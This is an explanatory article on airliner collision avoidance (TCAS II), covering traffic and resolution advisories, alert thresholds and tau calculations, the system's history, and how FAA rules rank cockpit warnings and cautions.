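# Staged alerts in the cockpit, from traffic advisory to resolution advisory, and what they offer AI systems that call on a human

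## What are traffic advisories and resolution advisories, and how do they fit among cockpit alerts?

A traffic advisory (TA) and a resolution advisory (RA) are the two alerts that an airliner's collision avoidance system gives its pilots about another aircraft. The TA normally comes first, with the spoken words "Traffic, traffic", and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger persists, the RA follows some seconds later and gives the crew a vertical speed to fly or to avoid, with spoken words such as "Climb, climb". The system airliners carry is TCAS II, a version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The international name for such equipment is Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS). When the latest version of TCAS II, 7.1, was about to enter service, an introductory booklet from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation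 regulator, put the number of TCAS II units in operation at about 25,000.

### Who keeps aircraft apart

Controllers on the ground do most to keep aircraft apart. They follow traffic on radar and give each crew a clearance, which is permission to fly a certain route at a certain altitude. Pilots also look out of the window and apply right-of-way rules to whatever they see. But a controller can overlook a conflict, and a pilot can easily misjudge what another aircraft is doing. *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the FAA's guidance for flight crews, also known as Advisory Circular 90-120, gives the example of a heavy aircraft flying slowly with its nose up. It is hard to tell from another cockpit whether that aircraft is climbing, level or descending.

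TCAS II is for encounters that get past both defences. The FAA calls it a last resort and wants air traffic procedures to be safe without relying on it. For the same reason, the system works independently of controllers and their radar. It does need the other aircraft to have a working transponder, a radio device that replies automatically when a radar or another aircraft interrogates it. The simplest kind replies with a four-digit identity code. A Mode C transponder adds altitude, and a Mode S transponder adds a unique address and can carry messages between two aircraft's collision avoidance systems.

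TCAS II's protection depends on what the other aircraft transmits. It cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder. An aircraft whose transponder sends no altitude can trigger a TA but never an RA, because every RA is a vertical instruction and TCAS II needs the other aircraft's altitude to calculate one. TCAS II does not instruct pilots to turn because it measures bearing too coarsely. According to the FAA, an aircraft converging at a right angle can appear on the display to be converging at 45 degrees. This is accurate enough to show a pilot roughly where to look, but not to steer by. A TA, which prompts the pilot to look, can therefore use worse information than an RA, which tells the pilot to manoeuvre.

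The safety studies that the FAA summarises found that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it, though it would also cause a few of its own. The protection rests on assumptions that can fail: that the other aircraft reports its altitude correctly and does not manoeuvre in a way that defeats the RA, and that the pilots respond as expected.

### One encounter, from detection to "Clear of conflict"

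Suppose an airliner is flying level at 16,000 feet and a second is climbing towards it. A controller has cleared the second crew to stop at 15,000 feet, but their aircraft keeps climbing. Both aircraft carry TCAS II.

The climbing aircraft's Mode S transponder broadcasts its address once a second. The level aircraft's TCAS receives the broadcast, interrogates that address, and derives range, altitude and a rough bearing from the replies. It interrogates every five seconds while the climbing aircraft is far off, increasing to once a second as it approaches. TCAS shows the climbing aircraft on the traffic display as a hollow diamond and fills it in once the aircraft is within six nautical miles and 1,200 feet vertically, all without making a sound in the cockpit.

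From successive replies, the computer estimates the time left to the closest point of approach, when the two aircraft will be nearest each other if neither changes course. It divides range by closing speed to get this estimate, which engineers call tau. At this altitude, the threshold for a TA is 45 seconds. Once the estimate falls below that, and the two aircraft are also close in height or soon will be, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and the diamond turns into an amber circle. One pilot keeps flying and prepares for a possible manoeuvre, while the other uses the display to search the sky. The FAA advises them not to leave their clearance because of a TA alone, and not to adjust the flight path in anticipation of an RA. A TA often ends without one.

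Here the other aircraft keeps coming, and at about 30 seconds the RA sounds. The computer has modeled a climb and a descent and compared the vertical separation each would give at the closest point of approach. If possible, it chooses a direction that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude, then normally picks the least disruptive instruction that still gives enough separation. The crew of the level aircraft hears "Climb, climb". The amber circle becomes a red square, and on the vertical speed indicator a green arc marks the rate to fly and red arcs mark the rates to avoid. A message over the Mode S link has restricted the other aircraft's system to downward choices, so its crew hears "Descend, descend" or "Level off, level off". Occasionally both systems choose the same direction at the same instant, and the one with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice.

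The pilot flying now disconnects the autopilot, unless it can fly the RA itself, and climbs. According to the FAA, the logic assumes that the manoeuvre starts within five seconds, with an acceleration of a quarter of g, and reaches 1,500 feet per minute. If a controller's instruction contradicts the RA, the crew should follow the RA, a rule that became notorious after the collision over Überlingen in 2002. If the climb is not enough, the system can strengthen the instruction ("Increase climb") or reverse it. Once there is enough vertical separation, the system weakens the instruction to "Level off, level off" to limit the departure from the assigned altitude. A departure of 300 to 500 feet is typically enough. After the closest point of approach, when the range begins to grow, the crew hears "Clear of conflict" and returns to its clearance. The crew should tell the controller about the RA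 as soon as workload allows, because most controllers have no other way of knowing about it.

Real encounters can skip steps. When two aircraft approach each other very fast vertically, an RA may come without a TA first. The system also doesn't announce "Clear of conflict" if it drops out of RA mode partway through, as it does close to the ground. The red arcs then disappear, but the FAA cautions that the aircraft may not yet be safely apart.

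The same two alerts could also have sounded if the second crew had been climbing fast toward 15,000 feet but was about to level off there as cleared. The FAA counts this among the most common causes of unwanted RAs. A nuisance alert is one that the logic issues correctly but the crew does not need. Much of the history of TCAS consists of attempts to reduce nuisance alerts.

### TCAS I and TCAS II

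A simpler system, TCAS I, issues only TAs. US rules require at least TCAS I on turbine-powered passenger aircraft with 10 to 30 seats, and TCAS II on commercial aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 33,000 pounds. A TA prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, but if they do not find it, TCAS I gives no instructions for avoiding it.

TCAS II also has a "TA only" setting on its control panel, in which it tracks traffic and issues TAs as usual but suppresses every RA. The FAA advises crews to use this setting as little as they can and to return to the full mode as soon as possible. The system also enters the TA-only state automatically at low altitude, under one of several inhibits, rules that suppress an alert in stated conditions.

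### Two "advisories" that rank higher than advisories

Cockpit designers sort alerts by how soon the crew must respond:

- **Warning:** the crew must be aware now and respond now.
- **Caution:** the crew must be aware now and respond later.
- **Advisory:** the crew must be aware and may have to respond later.

Traffic advisories (TAs) and resolution advisories (RAs) both rank above the lowest level of cockpit alert, which is also called an advisory. In Advisory Circular 90-120, the FAA explicitly sets the name aside and treats the RA as a warning, which appears in red and which the crew must notice and comply with at once. It treats the TA as a caution, which appears in yellow or amber.

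The TA fits the caution category less closely. The FAA says it generally requires immediate awareness and only "potentially" a response afterwards, since the other aircraft may pass without either pilot touching the controls. Judged by the response alone, a TA looks like an advisory. It is a caution because it needs the crew's immediate attention, since a search for traffic that starts half a minute late is of little use.

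Controllers also use the term "traffic advisory" for a spoken radio message that points out nearby aircraft to a pilot. A crew may receive one of these messages without a TA in the cockpit, or the reverse.

Although an RA ranks as a warning, some other warnings take priority over it. If a stall warning, a windshear warning or a "Pull up" alert for terrain sounds, TCAS silences its voice alerts and switches to its TA-only state, where it stays until ten seconds after the other warning ends. A crew cannot obey "Descend" and "Pull up" at the same time, so the designers decided in advance which one the pilots would hear.

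### How the system came about

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, airlines and aviation authorities began to look for a device that would still protect an aircraft when air traffic control had failed. The first designs did not rely on cooperation from the other aircraft. According to the FAA, they proved impractical largely because two crews avoiding each other must maneuver in complementary directions, which requires a dependable link between the aircraft.

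In the early work, John S. Morrell of the avionics manufacturer Bendix proposed measuring danger in time instead of distance, and the idea lasted. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart have plenty of room if they are on parallel tracks, but if they are closing head-on at 1,200 knots, they will meet in 15 seconds.

By the early 1970s, several manufacturers had collision avoidance systems that worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines rejected them. In the dense traffic around airports, the systems would have raised so many unnecessary alarms that crews would have stopped believing them. The systems also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. The Beacon Collision Avoidance System of the mid-1970s solved the second problem by using replies from the transponders that airliners, military aircraft and many light aircraft already carried for ground radar.

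The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, sent the FAA 116 recommendations on mid-air collisions between 1967 and 1987, according to its report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Eleven of them specifically addressed the need for an onboard collision avoidance system. After a light aircraft and an airliner collided over San Diego in 1978, the FAA stepped up its efforts, and in 1981 it decided to develop TCAS from the beacon design.

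Piedmont Airlines tested a prototype on scheduled flights for about 900 hours in 1982, with the displays hidden from the pilots so that observers could judge the alerts without anyone acting on them. In a second trial, in 1987, the pilots could see the displays and follow the RAs. In 1986, a DC-9 airliner and a small Piper had collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress then passed a law requiring the equipment. The FAA issued its rule in January 1989, giving passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats a deadline at the end of 1991, which Congress later extended to the end of 1993. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, required the equipment worldwide from 2003, in part because of a 1996 collision between a Saudia Boeing 747 and a Kazakh Ilyushin 76.

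Each later version addressed problems that had appeared in service. Version 6.04a, of 1993, mainly reduced nuisance alerts at low altitude and during level-offs. Before TCAS entered service, studies of radar data had suggested that in 90 per cent of cases an aircraft would need to deviate by less than 300 feet to resolve an RA. In practice crews often deviated much further, which controllers found disruptive. Version 7.0, which US operators began to install in late 1999, was therefore designed to issue fewer RAs and keep aircraft closer to their assigned altitude. It also let the system reverse an RA when both aircraft carried TCAS.

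Version 7.1, whose standard dates from June 2008, improved that reversal logic after a near-collision in Japan in 2001 and the Überlingen collision a year later. It also replaced the spoken phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which accompanied some RAs under version 7.0, with "Level off, level off". The correct response to the old phrase was always to reduce the rate of climb or descent, yet some pilots increased it and flew closer to the other aircraft. The FAA acknowledges that levelling off is a stronger manoeuvre than many of those encounters require, but says it accepts this because the crew can no longer mistake which way to go.

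## How does TCAS decide when to issue each alert?

TCAS II alerts the crew when another aircraft meets both a range test and an altitude test in the same second. An aircraft meets the range test if it is already close or is on course to be close within a set number of seconds. The altitude test works the same way for the difference in height. TAs and RAs both use these tests, but the TA thresholds are wider, so the TA normally comes first.

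The same inputs always produce the same TCAS alert, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's intergovernmental body for air traffic management. Those inputs don't include the clearance, the flight plan or the pilots' intentions, so TCAS cannot take into account that a climbing aircraft is about to level off.

The logic described here is from version 7.1, which is still current. A regulation published in February 2025 (European Union, 2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers to have either version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, a newer system with a different kind of logic.

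### Tracking, and the two time estimates

TCAS tracks each nearby aircraft and normally updates the track once a second. It calculates closing speed from successive range measurements. Vertical speed is harder to calculate because transponders report altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet, and TCAS has to time how long the other aircraft takes to cross each step. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute crosses a 25-foot step every second but a 100-foot step only every four seconds, so TCAS detects a change in vertical speed later with the larger steps. EUROCONTROL estimates that about a quarter of the aircraft seen by Mode S radars still report in 100-foot steps.

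From the track, TCAS calculates range tau, the time to the closest point of approach, and vertical tau, the time until both aircraft are at the same altitude:

- range tau = 3,600 × range in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots
- vertical tau = 60 × altitude difference in feet ÷ vertical closing speed in feet per minute

Range here means slant range, the straight-line distance between the two aircraft. If they are 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots, range tau is 60 seconds.

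That figure is right only if the aircraft are going to collide. If they will pass some distance apart, range tau is too high, and a technical paper from EUROCONTROL, *TCAS II RAs during parallel approaches due to tau–cap mechanism* (2023), derives the error. Suppose that both aircraft hold a constant velocity, that their relative speed is v, and that they will miss each other by a distance m. With t seconds left to the closest point of approach, the range is √(v²t² + m²), and dividing by the closing speed gives

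range tau = t + m² ÷ (v²t)

The second term is the error, and it grows as t shrinks. Range tau falls to a minimum of 2m/v, when the range is √2 times the miss distance, and then rises without limit even though the aircraft are still converging. For two aircraft with a relative speed of 480 knots that will pass one nautical mile apart, range tau reaches its minimum of 15 seconds when closest approach is actually 7.5 seconds away. A rising tau is therefore a sign that the aircraft will miss each other, provided neither turns.

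### Sensitivity levels and thresholds

The sensitivity level, which runs from 1 to 7, determines how small tau must be before an alert sounds. Higher levels give earlier alerts and more protection, but also more unnecessary alerts. To balance the two, the designers made the thresholds shorter near the ground and longer at higher altitudes.

Pilots can select two of the levels themselves, level 1 (standby) and level 2 ("TA only"). In normal mode, TCAS sets the level based on the aircraft's altitude, using level 2 below 1,000 feet above the ground. The design also allowed ground radars to order a lower level by data link, for instance around high-altitude airports, but EUROCONTROL reports that nobody ever put this into practice.

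The table lists the FAA's thresholds, with an added column for the gap between the TA and RA times. DMOD is a minimum distance for the range test, and ZTHR is a minimum height difference for the altitude test. ALIM is the vertical separation that an RA should produce at the closest point of approach.

| Own altitude (feet) | Level | TA tau (s) | RA tau (s) | Gap (s) | DMOD, TA / RA (nautical miles) | ZTHR, TA / RA (feet) | ALIM (feet) |
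|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 2 | 20 | no RA | none | 0.30 / none | 850 / none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 3 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 4 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 5 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 850 / 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 6 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 850 / 600 | 400 |
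| 20,000–42,000 | 7 | 48 | 35 | 13 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 850 / 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 7 | 48 | 35 | 13 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 1,200 / 800 | 700 |

If two aircraft with TCAS meet near a boundary between levels, both use the higher level so that one crew doesn't get its alert much later than the other. However, an aircraft in level 2 stays there. Each aircraft still sets ALIM according to its own altitude.

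### Why time alone fails in a slow closure

Suppose that at level 5 one aircraft is slowly overtaking another, closing at only 30 knots. Range tau does not fall to the RA threshold of 25 seconds until they are 0.21 nautical miles (about 1,270 feet) apart. If one then turned towards the other with an acceleration of a third of g, it would close that distance in about 11 seconds. Two aircraft flying side by side at the same speed have no closing speed, so plain tau would never trigger an alert, however near they were.

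TCAS therefore uses a modified tau. Kuchar (2006), in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, a paper for an international panel on surveillance systems, gives the formula, where r is the range:

modified tau = (r² − DMOD²) ÷ (r × closing speed)

Inside DMOD, TCAS sets the value to zero, so the range test passes whatever the closing speed. To find the range at which an alert becomes possible, set modified tau equal to the threshold T and solve for r. With v as the closing speed, the answer is

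r = ½ × [vT + √((vT)² + 4 × DMOD²)]

At level 5 this gives the following ranges, in nautical miles:

| Closing speed | Alert | Plain tau | Modified tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 knots | TA (40 s) | 5.33 | 5.44 |
| 480 knots | RA (25 s) | 3.33 | 3.42 |
| 30 knots | TA (40 s) | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 30 knots | RA (25 s) | 0.21 | 0.66 |

At 480 knots, the change brings each alert forward by less than a second. In the slow overtake, it roughly triples the alert range. The RA can then come about 80 seconds before the aircraft would meet at their present speeds, and the gap between the TA and the RA grows from 15 seconds to more than 30. The times in the threshold table are therefore accurate for fast encounters but too short for slow ones.

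DMOD is based on the hardest horizontal turn that commercial aircraft normally make, which EUROCONTROL's engineers take to be a third of g. An aircraft that accelerates at that rate for 25 seconds covers 0.55 nautical miles, which is the RA value of DMOD at level 5. The same calculation with the other RA times gives the other RA values, after rounding. In the slow overtake, an aircraft that turned towards the other at a third of g from 0.66 nautical miles away would reach it in about 23 seconds, so the crew would have nearly all of the intended warning time.

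There is another way to see what DMOD does. For aircraft on steady courses, the two formulas above combine into

modified tau = t + (m² − DMOD²) ÷ (v²t)

If the aircraft will miss by exactly DMOD, the second term is zero and modified tau equals the true time left. If they will pass closer than that, modified tau is less than the true time, so the alert comes early. If they will pass farther apart, modified tau is greater than the true time, so the alert comes late or never.

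TCAS uses ZTHR to solve the equivalent problem in height. Two level aircraft with 500 feet between them have no vertical closing speed, so TCAS cannot calculate a time until they reach the same altitude. The altitude test also passes whenever the height difference is below ZTHR, which for an RA is 600 feet at most levels.

TCAS predicts the vertical separation between two aircraft at two moments, one given by modified tau and the other by plain tau, and uses the smaller separation. The formula for modified tau is an approximation, and it can put the first moment much too early when the aircraft are already close. In one of Kuchar's examples, at level 7, they are 1.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 500 feet per second. The formula puts the two moments 13 seconds apart, whereas an exact calculation with the same third-of-g assumption puts them a quarter of a second apart. This error may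 lead TCAS to predict that the aircraft will cross in altitude when they will not, and to send the crew the wrong way.

Engineers had proposed formulas that estimate time more accurately, and Kuchar tested two of them in simulation. He ran 200,000 encounters in each of five altitude bands for every combination of formula, equipment and pilot response. Both formulas greatly reduced the risk in the highest band, where the simulated traffic included many slow closures. In encounters with aircraft without TCAS, however, they increased the risk in three of the other four bands and slightly increased it overall, probably because engineers had tuned the system's other rules to the less accurate formula. Kuchar concluded that the results did not support a change, and he knew of no case in service where the existing formula's weakness had caused trouble. EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide still describes the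 same formula.

### The TA test and the RA test

TCAS issues a TA only when modified tau is below the TA threshold and the vertical separation, either now or projected at the closest point of approach, is below the TA value of ZTHR.

If another aircraft doesn't report its altitude, TCAS assumes the worst case, that both aircraft are at the same altitude, and applies only the range test. To limit false alarms, it uses the shorter RA times for TAs about these aircraft and issues none when its own aircraft is above 15,500 feet.

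The RA test uses the shorter times and smaller distances in the table. TCAS further reduces the RA threshold for time to the same altitude when its own aircraft is flying level, or is climbing or descending in the same direction as the other aircraft but more slowly. EUROCONTROL gives this reduced threshold as 15 seconds at level 3, then 18, 20 and 22 seconds at levels 4 to 6, and 25 seconds at level 7.

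Suppose an airliner is level at 16,000 feet while another climbs towards it. The table gives an RA time of 30 seconds, but the level airliner's TCAS does not issue an RA until the other aircraft is 22 seconds from its altitude, unless the height difference is already below 600 feet. If the climbing aircraft levels off in those eight seconds, as its clearance may require, the level crew gets no RA. If it keeps climbing, its own TCAS will probably issue the first RA, since the reduced time does not apply to it. The climbing aircraft is also the better one to get the first RA, because it is causing the problem and can often solve it by levelling off. EUROCONTROL's monitoring shows that in most encounters between two aircraft with TCAS, only one gets an RA.

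The range test alone is enough for an RA if the other aircraft's TCAS has already chosen an RA that takes that aircraft through this one's altitude, and has sent a message to that effect.

### Aircraft that will pass well to one side

The range test uses distance and closing speed but not direction, so an aircraft that will pass a mile away can still satisfy it. Version 7.0 added a horizontal miss-distance filter, which estimates how far apart the aircraft will be at the closest point of approach and suppresses the RA if the estimate is reliable and larger than DMOD. The filter is the only part of the alerting logic that uses the other aircraft's bearing. If either aircraft turns, the estimate is no longer reliable and TCAS stops using the filter. The filter can also end an RA early, once it is clear that the aircraft will pass far enough apart.

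An older filter uses the rise in tau described above. When tau starts to increase, TCAS can usually suppress the alert, because the aircraft are going to miss. But if they are close, one late turn could put them on a collision course with too little time left for an RA. Within 1.7 nautical miles, TCAS therefore keeps the lower tau from earlier in the encounter. If that value is below the threshold, the range test keeps passing and only the altitude test can prevent an alert.

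EUROCONTROL's 2023 paper traces a series of unneeded RAs to this rule. In each case, two aircraft about one nautical mile apart horizontally and 600 feet vertically were approaching parallel runways. Both received RAs, and in some cases one abandoned its landing as a result. The figure of 1.7 nautical miles is √2 times the largest DMOD, the 1.1 nautical miles used at the highest altitudes, plus ten per cent. The same formula gives only about half a nautical mile at level 4. The designers used one value everywhere to avoid adding another altitude-dependent setting to code they had already verified.

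The paper stresses that very few parallel approaches fall into this window, and that pilots should follow these RAs anyway. A crew can't tell from the cockpit whether an old value has kept tau low or another aircraft is turning towards them.

### When one alert comes without the other

Most TAs are not followed by an RA, mainly because the TA thresholds are wider. For example, two aircraft flying level at about 8,000 feet, 700 feet apart in height, can trigger a TA, whose limit is 850 feet, but not an RA, whose limit is 600 feet. A climbing aircraft may also level off after the TA but before it triggers an RA, or the miss-distance filter may suppress only the RA. TCAS also cannot issue an RA if the other aircraft reports no altitude or if its own aircraft is too near the ground.

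An RA can come without a TA only if the situation changes quickly. Suppose one aircraft is flying level 1,000 feet below another, and range tau has already fallen to 20 seconds. That meets the range test for both alerts, but the height difference is too large for either. If the lower aircraft now starts to climb at 4,000 feet per minute, the time until the two reach the same altitude drops to 15 seconds, which is short enough for an RA at level 5. Depending on how fast the tracker registers the climb, the TA may sound a second or two before the RA or not at all. TCAS does not delay an RA to give the crew its full preparation time.

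### Choosing a direction and a strength

Once the tests show that an RA is needed, TCAS compares a climb with a descent and normally chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. It accepts less separation if that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude and still achieves ALIM. If only a crossing will achieve ALIM, TCAS issues a crossing RA, announced as "Climb, crossing climb" when the direction is up. EUROCONTROL notes that these RAs can give pilots the impression that TCAS is steering them into the other aircraft. TCAS also delays a crossing RA while the vertical separation is large, in case one aircraft levels off and makes the crossing unnecessary. The delay applies above 600 feet of separation if one aircraft is level or they are moving in opposite vertical directions, and above 850 feet if both are climbing or both descending.

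TCAS normally issues the weakest RA that still gives ALIM, meaning the one that requires the smallest change. The weakest RAs require no change. If a level aircraft at 8,000 feet is going to pass 400 feet below another, it already has more than the 350 feet it needs, so the RA only forbids a climb and the crew hears "Monitor vertical speed". Stronger RAs are "Level off, level off", then "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". An aircraft that is already climbing or descending fast enough gets "Maintain vertical speed, maintain".

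When two aircraft with TCAS start well apart and converge vertically, one climbing and the other descending, the first RA is usually "Level off", even if reversing direction would give more separation. Both crews probably intend to level off at adjacent altitudes anyway, so they are more likely to follow this RA. The FAA introduced this rule in version 7.0 because pilots had not followed most RAs to reverse direction, and controllers found the ones pilots did follow disruptive.

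### What the RA threshold allows for

The RA time has to cover the pilots' reaction and the manoeuvre. TCAS assumes that the pilots respond after 5 seconds, then accelerate at a quarter of g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The acceleration takes 3.1 seconds and covers about 39 feet. At level 5, where the RA time is 25 seconds, this leaves 16.9 seconds at the full rate, which adds 422 feet. The aircraft has therefore moved about 460 feet vertically by the closest point of approach, well over the level's ALIM of 350 feet.

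If the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond, the aircraft moves only about 335 feet and misses the target. For any threshold T and response delay d, both in seconds, the distance in feet is approximately

25 × (T − d − 1.55)

Each second of delay therefore reduces the vertical separation by 25 feet. The next table applies the formula to every level that has RAs. The last column gives the longest delay that still allows the aircraft to achieve ALIM.

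| Level | RA tau (s) | ALIM (feet) | Feet moved, 5 s delay | Feet moved, 10 s delay | Longest delay for ALIM (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 300 | 210 | 85 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 300 | 335 | 210 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 350 | 460 | 335 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 30 | 400 | 585 | 460 | 12.4 |
| 7, to 42,000 feet | 35 | 600 | 710 | 585 | 9.4 |
| 7, above 42,000 feet | 35 | 700 | 710 | 585 | 5.4 |

These figures assume that both aircraft start in level flight at the same altitude, that the other aircraft stays there, and that the RA comes exactly T seconds before the closest point of approach. Most real encounters begin with some vertical separation, so the aircraft has less distance to move. If the other crew also follows an RA, both aircraft add to the separation. But an aircraft that is descending when it gets "Climb" must first stop its descent, and a late RA leaves less time than the table allows.

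Even so, the margins differ widely between levels. At level 6, the pilot could take more than twice the assumed 5 seconds to respond and still reach ALIM. At level 3, the standard response falls 90 feet short of ALIM, so the design depends on existing separation or on the other aircraft. Aircraft can also miss ALIM and still avoid a collision by a wide margin. Engineers who test TCAS in simulation usually count a near mid-air collision as less than 100 feet of vertical separation, and a 10-second delay at level 5 still leaves more than three times that.

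The crew must not manoeuvre on a TA, so the TA can add to these distances only by shortening the delay after the RA. A crew that responds in 3 seconds instead of 5, because it was already watching the display, gains 50 feet. The 5-second figure is an assumption and doesn't show how fast pilots actually respond.

### Changing the RA along the way

TCAS checks its prediction every second and can strengthen, reverse or weaken an RA that no longer fits.

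TCAS strengthens an RA if the vertical separation is heading below ALIM, for instance because the other aircraft has also started to descend. "Level off" can become "Descend", and "Descend" can become "Increase descent", which calls for 2,500 feet per minute. The pilot is already manoeuvring when these later instructions come, and TCAS assumes a response within 2.5 seconds, half the time it allows for the first RA, and a sharper acceleration of about a third of g. If the pilot responds as assumed, an "Increase climb" RA issued 15 seconds before the closest point of approach adds about 195 feet of vertical separation.

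A reversal changes the direction of the RA, for example to "Descend, descend NOW". TCAS uses it when the original direction is not working, often because the other aircraft has manoeuvred in the same direction. EUROCONTROL lists minimum times that stop the RA from changing back and forth. TCAS must wait 5 seconds before this kind of reversal and 10 seconds before it weakens an RA, but it can strengthen one at once. When both aircraft have TCAS, the logic allows only one such reversal per encounter.

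The hard case for reversal is a vertical chase, in which one pilot follows the RA, the other doesn't, and both aircraft climb or descend together. Version 7.1 added logic to recognise this. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (Chludzinski, 2009), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which works on TCAS for the FAA, compared versions 7.0 and 7.1 in about 8.4 million simulated encounters. When one pilot ignored the RA, version 7.1 prevented 648 near mid-air collisions that had occurred under version 7.0 and caused 40 new ones. When the other aircraft had no TCAS, it prevented 223 and caused 18.

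Where both pilots followed their RAs, it prevented none and caused 23. Most of these involved an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute that received an RA to go the other way. The aircraft took so long to change direction that TCAS misclassified the encounter as a chase and reversed the RA unnecessarily. In 21 of the 23 cases, both aircraft also reported altitude in 100-foot steps, a combination Chludzinski expected to be rare with version 7.1. The change to "Level off" also helped on balance, solving 60 encounters and spoiling 17, partly because TCAS can more easily detect that a pilot is not responding when the first instruction is stronger.

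The FAA built these encounters to push TCAS to its limits, with manoeuvres timed to do the most harm. Their proportions don't match real traffic, so the counts don't measure the risk to passengers. The counts do show that a rule meant to protect a crew when another pilot disobeys has a drawback when everyone obeys.

TCAS weakens an RA to "Level off" once vertical separation reaches ALIM. The weakened RA stays in force until the range starts to increase or the miss-distance filter shows that the aircraft will pass far enough apart.

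### Alerts near the ground

Close to the ground TCAS removes its instructions one by one, beginning with the steepest descent. The heights below are above ground level, as EUROCONTROL gives them:

| Height | What TCAS suppresses |
|---|---|
| Below 1,550 feet | "Increase descent" RAs |
| Below 1,100 feet | All "Descend" RAs |
| Below 1,000 feet | All RAs |
| Below 500 feet | The voice for TAs, though they still appear on the display |

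Each limit is 100 feet higher for a climbing aircraft and 100 feet lower for a descending one, so that alerts do not switch on and off repeatedly over hilly terrain. An aircraft on approach therefore gets RAs until it descends below 900 feet, and one that has just taken off gets none until it reaches 1,100 feet. The FAA gives the first limit as 1,450 feet, which is EUROCONTROL's value for a descending aircraft. Some aircraft also have TCAS set to suppress "Climb" RAs at high altitude or in the landing configuration, where they could not climb fast enough to comply.

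If an RA is active when the aircraft descends through one of these limits, TCAS replaces it with a weaker RA in the same direction. "Increase descent" becomes "Descend", and "Descend" becomes an instruction not to climb. At the last limit, the RA changes to a TA with no spoken notice, not even "Traffic, traffic". From there to the runway, the crew can receive only TAs, which mattered in the 2025 collision over Washington.

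## How does a cockpit rank its alerts, and where does time come in?

The main US rule on cockpit alerts ranks them by how soon the crew must notice and respond, but it doesn't specify times in seconds. Each hazard system has its own timing. For example, TCAS normally issues its caution 10 to 15 seconds before its warning, while a common terrain warning system leaves about 30 seconds between the two.

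### Two questions that fix the rank

Section 25.1322 of the US aviation regulations sets the rules for cockpit alerts. Its current text, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, took effect in January 2011. An alert must give the crew the information they need to identify what is abnormal and decide what to do about it, if anything. The crew must be able to notice and understand the alert in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts occur together. The alert must disappear once the condition ends.

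A designer ranks an alert by how soon the crew must know about it and how soon they must respond. The rank then determines the alert's colour and how many senses it must reach.

| Rank | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Colour | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | immediately | immediately | red | at least two |
| Caution | immediately | afterwards | amber or yellow | at least two |
| Advisory | but not immediately | perhaps, afterwards | any except red or green | no minimum |

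Cautions and warnings both require the crew's immediate awareness, so the FAA requires both to alert the crew through two senses. During drafting, the aircraft manufacturer Cessna argued that a single cue was enough for some cautions. The FAA kept the requirement for both ranks, explaining in the preamble to the final rule, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), that a second cue helps to ensure immediate awareness.

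The FAA's guidance for designers, Advisory Circular 25.1322-1, also titled *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), counts a decision or a search for more information as a response, not only a movement of the controls. By that definition, a crew that hears "Traffic, traffic" and looks for the other aircraft is already responding, and it ought to do so at once. The circular still treats the TA as a caution, although the need for an immediate response makes it look more like a warning.

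Alerts are ranked by how soon the crew must respond, not by how much harm the condition could do. A traffic advisory and the resolution advisory that follows it concern the same possible collision, and the second ranks higher only because less time is left. A condition that could destroy the aircraft may rank as a caution if the crew has time to deal with it. The same condition can also change rank during a flight, and according to the circular, designers may need to move an alert up a rank in some phases.

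Severity instead affects how reliable the alert has to be. The FAA's guidance on terrain warning systems, *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval of a Terrain Awareness and Warning* (2000), limits the probability of a false alert caused by a hidden fault to one in 10,000 per flight hour. It sets the same limit for a hidden fault that stops the system from alerting at all.

The FAA could have been more exact about time. Its draft rule described the response to a caution as "less urgent" than the response to a warning. Boeing, a private citizen and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked the FAA to delete those words or define them, and the FAA deleted them. The words still appear undefined in the circular's glossary.

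### What the coloured lights left out

The previous version of the rule, from 1977, covered only the colour of lights. Red meant a hazard that might need immediate action, amber meant action might be needed later, and green meant safe operation. Other colours could mark a change of status. According to *Flightcrew Alerting* (2009), the FAA's proposal for the new rule, each light normally stood for a single measurement, such as high oil temperature in an engine. A pilot who saw two red lights had to work out which problem to deal with first.

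By 2009, most cockpits had screens that could show a ranked list of messages, and manufacturers needed special approvals to install equipment that the 1977 rule did not cover. The FAA also noted that the rule did not define an advisory, set an order of priority or require any sound. Nor did it require an alert to identify the problem or do anything to limit nuisance alerts. In 2001, a joint government and industry team that had studied approach and landing accidents had already recommended "smart" alerting, with fewer redundant alerts and logic that takes the phase of flight into account.

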